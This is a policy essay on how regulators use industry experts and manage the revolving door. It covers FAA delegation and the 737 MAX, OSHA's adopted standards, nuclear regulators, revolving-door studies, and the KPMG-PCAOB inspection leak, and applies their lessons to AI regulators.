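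Congress first authorised designees in the 1920s, before the FAA existed, according to *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009). When the FAA opened, the engineers it inherited already worked with designees, and Douglas expected approval of its DC-8 jet within months. Without designees, the FAA would have had to recruit many engineers from manufacturers that were busy building jets, which was probably reason enough to keep the system.

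The young agency was also in a good position to supervise designees. Many government engineers had built their careers as the industry developed and had worked on a wide range of new designs. Two of them, Scanlan and Rosenbaum, wrote one of the earliest books on flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing. Engineers with this background were likely to notice when a designee made a poor argument.

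### What the 1980 review found

In May 1979, an engine tore off a DC-10 as it left Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA was 20 years old by then, so the National Academies' review of its certification work is evidence of how well delegation had lasted.

About 370 FAA engineers worked on certifying aircraft of all types. A team of 20 to 30 handled a new airliner, and most of its members had other duties too. Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers on its 767 at the peak of design. Lockheed estimated that certifying a wide-body aircraft meant submitting 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. A team of 30 that spent an hour on each drawing would have needed more than five years to review them all.

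The reviewers found that industry engineers were more competent and more up to date than the FAA's. They considered this inevitable for design details, but found that the FAA had too few people who could judge the major decisions. FAA staff asked useful questions, though much of the benefit came from company engineers noticing what they had missed as they explained their work. FAA staff usually gave the designees' reports only a cursory review. The reviewers concluded that a type certificate showed that a design met the letter of the rules, but not necessarily their spirit.

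Some of the causes were ordinary management problems. Engineers in the two main regional offices spent 60% to 75% of their time on work other than certifying new types. The office responsible for Douglas and Lockheed had operated for nearly a year without a director, a deputy director or a chief engineer. Staff worried that their superiors would not support them if they asked a manufacturer for more than the exact wording of a rule required. The generation that had grown up with the industry was also retiring, and its successors expected the work to be less interesting.

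Even so, the review called designees "indispensable" and recommended keeping them. It argued that engineers protect their professional reputations and that manufacturers want safe aircraft. It also relied on FAA staff to supervise the designees and make the most critical decisions themselves. But it had just criticised the competence of those staff, so its case for delegation depended partly on improvements that the FAA had yet to make.

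The National Academies recommended that the FAA create a central engineering group, starting with 20 to 30 specialists, to question the basic design choices at a few key stages. The group would eventually take in half to three-quarters of the agency's existing engineers and test pilots, with no significant increase in posts. The FAA had already announced a plan to recruit national specialists in subjects such as advanced materials. According to Downer, in the 1990s the agency had identified a need for 23 of these specialists, authorised 11 posts and filled eight.

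### From individual designees to company units

Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330%, while the branches' own staff, who supervised them, grew by 31%, according to GAO figures that Downer relays. The number of designees per FAA employee rose from about three to 11, and was more than 30 in some of the most technically complex areas. GAO estimated in 1993 that designees carried out 90% to 95% of certification activities.

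The FAA was also giving up decisions it had meant to keep. It delegated nearly all the work on a new computerised flight management system for Boeing's 747-400 because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or check compliance. It delegated least in established fields such as aircraft structures, where it was better able to judge the results.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it delegate to a company unit instead of to individual engineers. The company selects the unit's members and manages their work. Previously, each designee had regular contact with a named FAA official. Under the new system, Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives communicated with FAA specialists through managers and advisers. This spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but its engineers heard less from the people who knew the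 aircraft best.

A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, criticised the change in a Skift article (2013), warning of a slide toward industry certifying itself. He noted that industry members made up the committee that had helped develop the new process. Regulators had just grounded Boeing's 787 because of battery fires. The safety board later found that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission.

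### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes by pushing the nose down when it should not have.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some certification documents did not reflect these changes. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

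The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The agency had intended company units to handle well-understood and low-risk designs, but the delegated work included safety documents for MCAS that it had originally kept for itself.

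The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. There was about one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

A designee may understand a design perfectly and still be a poor source of information for the regulator. Boeing's representatives sometimes raised important problems inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives reported experiencing undue pressure.

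The investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, called the delegation excessive and described the result as regulatory capture. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

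The second explanation, too little involvement, fits MCAS better. FAA engineers would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details, as the House committee concluded. MCAS was therefore mainly a case of ignorance in the sense used earlier, though Boeing helped cause it by failing to pass on information. The committee has a stronger case for capture in two other episodes, which involved a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In both, the FAA's technical staff identified a risk but senior managers sided with Boeing, a problem that more or better engineers would not have solved.

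### The 2020 reform and the case for delegation

In early October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, Congress told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company unit's approved manual, with limited exceptions. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 removed that wording, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The new law kept company units but gave the FAA more control over them. The FAA must approve each member selected for a design company's unit since January 2022, according to the statute published by govinfo. It must also appoint safety advisers to communicate with members throughout certification, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. Supervisors who put undue pressure on members face civil penalties. The FAA may no longer delegate certification of a "novel or unusual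 design feature" of a critical component, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.

AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that the law also authorised more than $75 million over three years to recruit and retain technical staff. That is about $25 million a year, enough for about 125 specialists if each costs $200,000 a year with benefits. Replacing a quarter of Boeing's 1,500 representatives with full-time government engineers at the same cost would take $75 million every year. The saving from delegation is uncertain because many representatives spend only part of their time on FAA work, but manufacturers clearly bear a large cost that the public would otherwise pay.

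Delegation also gives the FAA access to engineers who work on the design every day and whose knowledge stays current without a government training budget. Most aviation authorities use some version of delegation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' own representatives did most certification work. Delegation deserves only part of the credit, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents. Still, that record makes it hard to argue that delegation usually produces unsafe aircraft.

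Taking work back into the agency does not guarantee independence either. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which was one of the most sensitive issues after the crashes.

### Judging the people instead of the technology

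John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that regulators could not judge complex technology well even with unlimited staff and resources, because the necessary knowledge comes from designing and building it. He says they instead judge the engineers, by learning who is careful, honest and respected by colleagues. Downer calls this second-order regulation.

His main example is a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. Before the test can produce a pass or fail, someone must choose the birds' size, number and speed, and decide which part of the engine is most vulnerable. The FAA specified 200 knots, roughly an airliner's takeoff speed. Pilots argued for 250 knots, since aircraft may fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA replied that a slower bird can put more stress on a fan blade, because the blade cuts off a heavier slice of it. Settling that argument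 takes judgement about how a particular blade behaves, and the manufacturer's engineers have the most experience with it.

Downer borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between contributory expertise, the ability to do technical work, and interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work with the people who do it and tell which of them to take seriously. He thinks FAA engineers have interactional expertise, and that it is enough to supervise designees. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence gave a similar account of contractors, describing some teams as fit for safety-critical work and others in the same organisation as people "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

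In 1998 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, gave the FAA related advice, recommending that it examine the competence and integrity of design organisations instead of looking for faults in particular designs. The committee's members included current or retired staff of Pratt & Whitney, Sikorsky, Boeing, Airbus and General Electric (National Academy of Sciences, 1998). Their experience made them well qualified to give that advice, but their industry also stood to benefit from it.

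The 737 MAX case partly supports Downer. A regulator that judges people has to choose them and talk to them, and the 2005 change reduced the FAA's ability to do either. On this view, the FAA lost familiarity with both Boeing's engineers and the aircraft, and the 2020 law was right to restore direct approval and communication.

But the case also counts against Downer's stronger claim that regulators cannot judge the technology. FAA engineers mainly needed to know what MCAS did to see that it could overpower a pilot's controls. The 1980 review found that the FAA and the manufacturers were more evenly matched in flight testing than in design, and it expected a small group of good specialists to judge the main design choices from a sample of the data. Much of Downer's evidence shows that the FAA did not understand certain systems, which leaves open whether a better-staffed FAA could have understood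 them.

When a regulator relies on engineers it trusts, it can also leave out people with different concerns. Downer notes that campaigners have long argued for smoke hoods and rear-facing seats, which might help passengers survive a crash. Aviation insiders tend to define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, so they pay less attention to such measures.

Second-order regulation works best when experience shows whether the people the regulator trusted were right. Airliners provide that experience because they make millions of flights a year and a new design usually resembles an older one. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to provide a similar record. An AI regulator would be in a worse position than the FAA, because a developer may replace its leading model within months, before anyone has learned much about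 how good its engineers' safety judgements were.

### Adopting industry standards

A new agency can draw on outside expertise by adopting standards that experts have already written. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most American workplaces, opened in April 1971 with almost no rules of its own. Its founding law gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without the usual public rulemaking. OSHA published its first large set within about a month of opening. Many of the consensus standards came from the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association, private bodies whose committees included industry experts.

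OSHA could not have written or checked thousands of provisions in that time. The committees had written many of them as advice to companies, not as law. Some were obsolete or had little to do with safety, such as a requirement for open-front toilet seats. Employers ridiculed them, which damaged the new agency's reputation. In 1978 OSHA revoked more than 900 provisions.

Outdated limits on exposure to chemicals did more lasting harm. In 1971, OSHA adopted limits for about 400 substances, mostly from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. It tried to update them together in 1989, but a federal court struck down the new limits in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each one well enough. Replacing the 1971 limits required a great deal of analysis, though OSHA had been able to adopt them with almost none, and most are still in force.

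Adopting standards in bulk still made sense for an agency that had to start inspecting workplaces. A better founding law would have made the borrowed rules expire after five or ten years unless the agency reviewed them, and would have provided staff for the reviews.

Using a good standard also requires someone who can tell whether a company has followed it. Boeing chose to develop the 737 MAX under an industry standard for finding design errors in complex aircraft systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found areas where Boeing's processes could have better met the standard's aims, and recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers apply such standards properly.

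### Contractors and government laboratories

Contractors work for the agency instead of the regulated firm, so their interests are easier to align with the agency's. They can also ask agency staff about problems that few would raise with their own supervisors. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA hired the MITRE Corporation, its early partner on air traffic automation, to survey its safety staff. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate work appropriately.

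The EU AI Office can also buy expertise. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The contracts give a small office access to several specialist teams at once. But few evaluators are qualified, and some of them may also want contracts from AI developers.

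The office would otherwise depend heavily on what the developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used. Outside evaluators could help, but the office would have to verify their work too. It could give a contractor a model with a known weakness to see whether the contractor finds it, or occasionally have two contractors test the same model independently.

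Government laboratories can provide more continuity than short contracts. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began work in 1947 with the wartime atomic bomb project's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. New regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, but when a 1954 law allowed private companies to build nuclear power plants, the government knew more about reactors than the companies did.

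The same law required the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, so its scientists worked for an organisation that wanted reactors built. During long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, which depended on the AEC for funding, questioned whether the agency's rules for emergency cooling systems were strict enough.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because of this conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation when it opened in January 1975, and the laboratories went to a separate energy research agency. The NRC therefore had to pay for laboratory work that its predecessor had controlled.

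The NRC also needed a way to check such work, as a large study of reactor accidents soon showed. The AEC had commissioned the study from a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with help from the laboratories and contractors, and the NRC published the final version in 1975. After critics attacked it, the NRC asked another group of outside experts to review it. They reported in 1978 that the study's methods were useful but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. A young regulator can thus use one group of outside experts to check another, though here the correction took more than three years.

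### Secondees and advisory panels

A secondee is someone another employer lends to the agency for a fixed time. Unlike contractors, secondees usually work beside the agency's own staff, who can learn from them every day. Since 1970, US law has allowed federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations for up to two years at a time, and normally for no more than four years in total. Private companies cannot lend staff under this law.

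In December 2025, the US AI testing centre, then called CAISI, advertised guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary federal jobs. Guest researchers may bring methods that the centre would take months to develop. But they take much of what they learn back to their employers, so the centre should ask them to document their work and train a permanent colleague. Secondees from regulated companies also raise concerns that they could gain access to competitors' secrets.

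Advisory panels attract senior people who would not take a full-time government job. The AEC set up a reactor safety committee in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller, and in 1953 it became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In June 1956 the committee told the AEC that there was not enough evidence to be sure that a new type of reactor could operate safely at a site near Detroit. The AEC approved construction two months later and did not publish the advice.

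In 1957 Congress gave the committee a permanent legal basis and required it to review every application for a power reactor and make its reports public. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but no longer in secret. This openness probably increased the committee's influence more than adding eminent members would have.

The EU's scientific panel on AI began its work in 2026 and has 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate the model, but it does not have to act on an alert. The panel is separate from the Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society groups present their own views.

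The panel's sixty experts have other jobs. Working full time, they would almost double the technical capacity of the two enforcement units. If each gave two days a month, they would supply 1,440 days a year, about as much as six or seven full-time employees. The panel is better suited to questioning the office's methods and noticing neglected risks than to testing every new model.

### Buying work the agency can check

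These cases suggest that an agency can use outside experts for work it is able to check. It can check a sample rather than repeat all the work. For example, an FAA engineer can recalculate a few of a designee's results, and an AI evaluator can rerun some of a contractor's tests. The agency's staff need to know enough to choose those samples well and to recognise a bad answer.

A regulator also has to know what work there is to check. The FAA could not ask for a better analysis of MCAS because it did not understand how the software had changed. So a regulator should keep control of the list of risks, require firms to report design changes, and speak directly to the people doing the delegated work. OSHA's early standards failed for a different reason. The agency could read every provision but did not have time to judge them before they became law.

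Routine work is the safest to delegate. An agency that has seen a hundred similar stress calculations can compare the next one with them. The agency's own specialists should review new features, even though outside experts know more about them, because nobody yet has a record to judge the answer against. The 2020 aviation law makes roughly this distinction.

An AI regulator that drew the same line could delegate much less, because many of the capabilities it has to assess are new, and so are the tests for them. It might safely hire a contractor to run an established cybersecurity test, but it would need its own researchers to decide whether the test still measures the danger in the latest model.

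## Managing moves between the regulator and the firms it oversees

The specialists who can check a company's calculations or a contractor's tests usually learned the work in industry, and many of them will go back to it. Those who came from a firm may still see problems the way the firm does, while those who hope to join one soon have a reason to please or impress it. An agency therefore needs different safeguards for people joining and people leaving.

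Most officials who leave do not become lobbyists, although moves into lobbying attract the most criticism. *Foot Out the Door*, which covers more than 15,000 US officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, identified 692 who became lobbyists, about 6.5% of those who left. The count doesn't include engineers who return to a design office, though at a technical regulator this move is probably more common than lobbying.

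### People who come in from industry

Some of the most relevant evidence on people who join a regulator from industry comes from Australia, where the federal government began inspecting nursing homes against new national standards in 1987. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied the inspectors during the system's first decade and found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness.

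Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to take a less tough attitude to enforcement, which is one of three forms of capture. Their past jobs did not predict the other two forms, which were more likely among inspectors who hoped to move to an industry job. These results concern attitudes, and a sympathetic inspector may still record every violation.

Past employment mattered less at the SEC, the US securities regulator. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) compared SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference in case results across 195 lawyer-case pairs. Law firms have many clients, so their former lawyers may feel less attached to any one company than former nursing home managers feel to nursing homes.

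Two older studies of US broadcasting commissioners provide little evidence on whether industry experience biases regulators. deHaan and colleagues cite them as evidence that industry experience made commissioners friendlier to broadcasters, while *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites them as finding no bias toward industry. Whichever reading is right, the commissioners' party loyalties could explain their votes.

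Rank probably matters as much as background. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and argue that the risk of capture among the agency's elite has been neglected. They worry that the heads of SEC divisions may bring cultural biases with them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). A division head who thinks like a bank's lawyer can affect hundreds of cases, whereas a junior examiner with the same outlook affects only a few and works under supervision.

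The usual safeguard for new arrivals is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest. US ethics rules normally keep new federal employees away from specific matters involving a former employer for one year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. This is harder to manage when many recruits come from the same firm. If an agency has just hired four of its ten model testers from one AI developer, only the other six can test that developer's models for the first year, and they know the least about how the company works. An agency loses less expertise to recusal if it hires from several firms and from universities.

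### What a future employer pays for

Officials who expect to leave can improve their job prospects by becoming known as experts or by doing favours for firms that might hire them. Which works better depends on what employers want.

Suppose an official can handle a case rigorously or go easy on the firm. Rigour raises the official's later earnings by S, because it builds skill or displays it. Leniency raises them by F, because the employer rewards the favour. The agency discovers an improper favour with probability q, and discovery costs the official D. An official who cares only about money will be lenient when:

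F > S + q × D

If S is £20,000, F is £30,000 and D is £100,000, a 5% chance of discovery makes the right-hand side £25,000. This is less than F, so an official gains more financially from leniency. Rigour becomes the better choice if the chance of discovery is 15%, because the right-hand side rises to £35,000. Most officials also care about doing the job properly, which makes leniency less attractive than the formula implies.

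Economists have two main hypotheses about how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators. Under the human capital or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, it mainly encourages officials to build expertise that firms value. Under the rent-seeking or quid pro quo hypothesis, it mainly encourages them to favor the firms that might hire them. Neither requires an explicit bargain, since an official can guess what a future employer would like.

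*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) explains why a government might want to let officials take jobs in the industry they regulate. Officials who study an industry to make themselves employable also become better at regulating it. They may also regulate more aggressively, because being tough and competent shows outside firms their ability. Banning these moves would remove both incentives.

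Che's most surprising result is that some collusion between inspectors and firms can help the agency. In an invented example, inspectors on a flat salary have little reason to search hard and find 20% of violations. If they could trade their silence for a job offer, they would search harder and find 60%. Suppose half of the attempted deals fail and the inspectors then report what they found. The agency learns of 30% of violations, up from 20%. If more than two-thirds of the deals succeed, it learns of fewer than 20% and is worse off than it was without collusion.

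An agency could get the extra effort in this example without corruption by rewarding good inspections directly, with promotions or bonuses, so the example doesn't justify tolerating bribery. Che's argument is better founded in its claim that officials with no career prospects outside the agency have one less reason to become experts.

The skill incentive also has a drawback. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that officials who can later sell their knowledge of the rules may come to prefer complicated ones. An agency could then have rigorous staff but rules that few outsiders other than its former employees understand.

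### Tests on lawyers, bank regulators and patent examiners

The larger statistical studies all cover agencies well past their first decade, but they can still show how officials respond to the prospect of an outside job, an issue any new agency with scarce specialists faces.

deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection in 2011, 196 of them were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The researchers used three signs of toughness: the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive personally. They did not count settlements as a sign of weakness, because 93% of cases settled.

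In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger amounts than their colleagues. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. When firms were ranked by how often they do this work, joining a firm at the 75th percentile rather than one in the middle was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

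Ability alone would not explain why the pattern appeared mainly among lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC work, although able lawyers may get both better results and better job offers. The pattern also remained after controlling for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. There were some signs of favours too. Lawyers who left for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff.

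Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US federal or state bank regulators, and compared their career moves with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. Slightly more officials left for private employers when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they were being lenient to win jobs. Many more people also joined the agencies at those times, perhaps to learn rules that had become valuable to know.

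That result counts against widespread favour-trading, though the researchers call the test "admittedly naïve". It compares totals, so it cannot detect an examiner who went easy on one bank. Strict enforcement also gives officials heavy workloads and creates compliance jobs at banks, and either could increase departures regardless of how the officials had behaved.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied individual decisions by linking just over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from a firm they liked.

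Patent examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. The average grant rate was 63%. The extra patents also appear to have been worse, since patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

An examiner might have admired a firm's work and joined it for that reason. Several further results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

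- Examiners were also lenient toward other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them, by about five points with the fullest controls. They presumably did not know which local firm would have a vacancy.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

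These results are the strongest evidence that the hope of a job can bias decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend limits on later employment. Such limits could put off good applicants, and an examiner who hopes to leave may work harder overall even while favouring some firms.

### Evidence from a salary threshold

A cooling-off period bars people who leave a public post from taking certain jobs or lobbying former colleagues for a set time. In the United States, senior officials may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for one year after leaving. Whether most career staff count as senior depends on their basic pay. The threshold was $172,400 in 2021, so an official could avoid the restriction by earning slightly less.

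Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied payroll records covering 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021. In 33 agencies, unusually many salaries fell just below the threshold at which post-employment restrictions apply. The researchers estimate that 49% of regulators in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 each to stay free to take industry jobs. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law set a similar threshold for them.

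SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, which makes the agency a useful check. Their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now had fewer job options outside the agency, then increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that those options had been making them more lenient.

Both this and the earlier finding that SEC lawyers bound for specialist firms were tougher could be true, because deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had already filed in court. A lawyer may fight hard in court but open fewer cases, or quietly drop doubtful ones. The restriction may also have persuaded some lawyers to stay longer at the SEC, giving them more reason to impress their managers.

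Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that agencies with this clustering issued fewer and less burdensome rules than other agencies. That comparison is weaker, because a securities regulator and a farm credit agency differ in many ways besides their staff's job prospects. Staff who kept their pay below the threshold had earlier earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, so they were often among the people an agency would most want to keep.

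### Why the results differ

| Decision | Who controls it | How easily others can spot leniency | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to demand in an SEC court case | A legal team, with approval from the commissioners | Fairly easily, since a judge, opponents and the press can follow the case | Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were tougher |
| Whether to bring an SEC case at all | SEC lawyers and their managers | With difficulty, because the SEC does not name people it investigated and did not charge | Lawyers did more after a rule limited their outside options |
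| Whether to grant a patent | Mostly one examiner | With difficulty, because supervisors seldom check closely | Examiners favoured future employers |

Visible work raises both S and q in the formula. When a lawyer argues a case in open court, the opposing firm can see how good the lawyer is, and an unusually small penalty may attract attention. At the patent office, a supervisor must approve each decision by a junior examiner, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own cases, and the office rewards them for their unit's output.

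Whether the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient also depends on the type of employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't pay the damages, and tough enforcement brings it more clients, so it has little reason to avoid hiring a lawyer who beat it. A law firm that files patents benefits directly from each extra patent granted. A regulated manufacturer or bank has even more to gain from leniency, so the SEC lawyers' record is a poor guide to how officials will act if they later join a company they regulate.

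AI evaluators would usually move to one of the few companies whose models they have tested, so offending one company could rule out a large share of the best jobs. But these companies compete fiercely for skilled researchers, many of whom could get an offer without doing anyone a favour, so S is unusually high in AI. F could also be high if one favourable finding lets a company release a model months earlier.

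Closer internal checks would help in either case without losing the agency any recruits. The agency could require two signatures on each finding, record every decision to drop a concern, and have someone from another team review a random sample of those decisions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also suggest that stronger internal governance may do more than longer restrictions on former staff.

### How inspection plans reached KPMG

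Each year the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) chooses a sample of an audit firm's work to inspect, and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspection. If the firm knew which audits the inspectors would examine, it could tidy up those files and leave the rest alone.

In 2015, about two years after the PCAOB's first decade ended, KPMG had worse inspection results than its main competitors and was under pressure to improve them. It hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG, and he took confidential documents with him. At their request, he told his new superiors which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year.

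Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, passed information to Sweet and soon joined KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, then gave Holder the selections for 2016 and 2017. In 2016 KPMG staff reviewed some of the selected audits again and revised the paperwork during the 45 days auditors have to complete their files.

The leak ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported the leak. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and a separate one about cheating on training exams.

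An outright one-year ban on joining an audit firm would have made Sweet's documents much less useful, because the 2015 inspections would have been over by the time he could join one. It would not have stopped Wada, who leaked while he was still an inspector. The PCAOB's more basic mistake was to let people who might soon work for KPMG see the list that KPMG most wanted and, in Sweet's case, take it with him.

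To reduce the risk of staff leaking its inspection plans, a new agency can limit each year's plan to the few people who need it, log every download, and cut off an employee's access on the day they start talking to a regulated firm about a job. The PCAOB could have chosen some of the audits it inspected only after the 45-day deadline for completing audit files, when KPMG could no longer properly revise the files. An AI evaluator could similarly draw its final test questions at random on the day of the test.

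Inspectors learn from each other's cases, so a small team will repeat mistakes if its members can't see each other's work. It therefore makes sense to restrict access to the inspection schedule and the test questions, which firms could exploit at once, but to share methods and past results freely within the agency.

### The rules now in force

US law mostly lets former officials take any job but restricts what they do in it. *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (Congressional Research Service, 2012) says the general restrictions cover representation, such as lobbying current officials for a private employer, with narrow exceptions for bank examiners and procurement officials. Another Congressional Research Service report, *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*, sets out the lifetime and two-year bans on changing sides.

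| Who | Restriction after leaving | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any US executive branch employee | May not represent another party to the government on a specific matter they worked on personally | For life |
| Any US executive branch employee | The same, for specific matters under their official responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior US officials | May not try to influence their former agency for someone else, or help foreign governments and parties to influence US officials | One year |
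| Senior US bank examiners | May not take pay from a bank they were responsible for examining | One year |
| Senior UK civil servants | May need approval for a new outside job, with possible delays or conditions | Two years |
| Other UK civil servants | The same, where the new job raises a conflict | Normally one year |

The one-year limit on senior US officials restricts only some of the work they can do after leaving. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of an SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. For a year she may not argue a case against the SEC or sit in on a meeting with its staff, but she may advise colleagues who do and discuss SEC business with members of Congress. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years.

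The salary threshold also exempts most specialists from the limit. It is based on basic pay, excluding the supplement for local wages, and no grade on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, reaches it. Among technical staff, the limit therefore applies mainly at agencies with their own higher scales. If a regulator wins the right to pay its experts more, some may refuse a raise to stay below the threshold.

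The Business Appointment Rules can delay when British civil servants, including staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI), start a new job. Breaking the rules carries no criminal penalty, and enforcement relies on contracts, publicity and the cooperation of the new employer. In October 2025 the government closed the committee that had advised on the most senior cases and gave its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission. EU staff, including those at the AI Office, must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it or set conditions.

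### Disclosure and the sale of shares

Disclosure rules hardly hurt an agency's recruitment. For two years after leaving, former SEC employees must file a statement before representing someone in front of the agency, even on a matter they never handled. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, used these statements in *Revolving Regulators* to trace who had hired SEC staff. It also identified people who may have been required to file but had not. Disclosure depends on someone reading the statements and noticing when one is missing, and a new agency rarely gives anyone that job.

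An official who owns shares in a company gains when the company does well, even if the official has disclosed the shares. A blind trust, in which a manager invests without telling the owner what the trust holds, can solve this problem for a broad portfolio. It works badly for a large stake in one private company, because the owner knows the trust probably still holds it.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, avoided the problem by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The New York Times quotes him as saying that he has a mortgage, "so it wasn't a trivial decision at all". A stake worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would have grown to more than $11 million at the valuation investors were discussing in May 2026, even if new share issues had halved the holder's percentage of the company.

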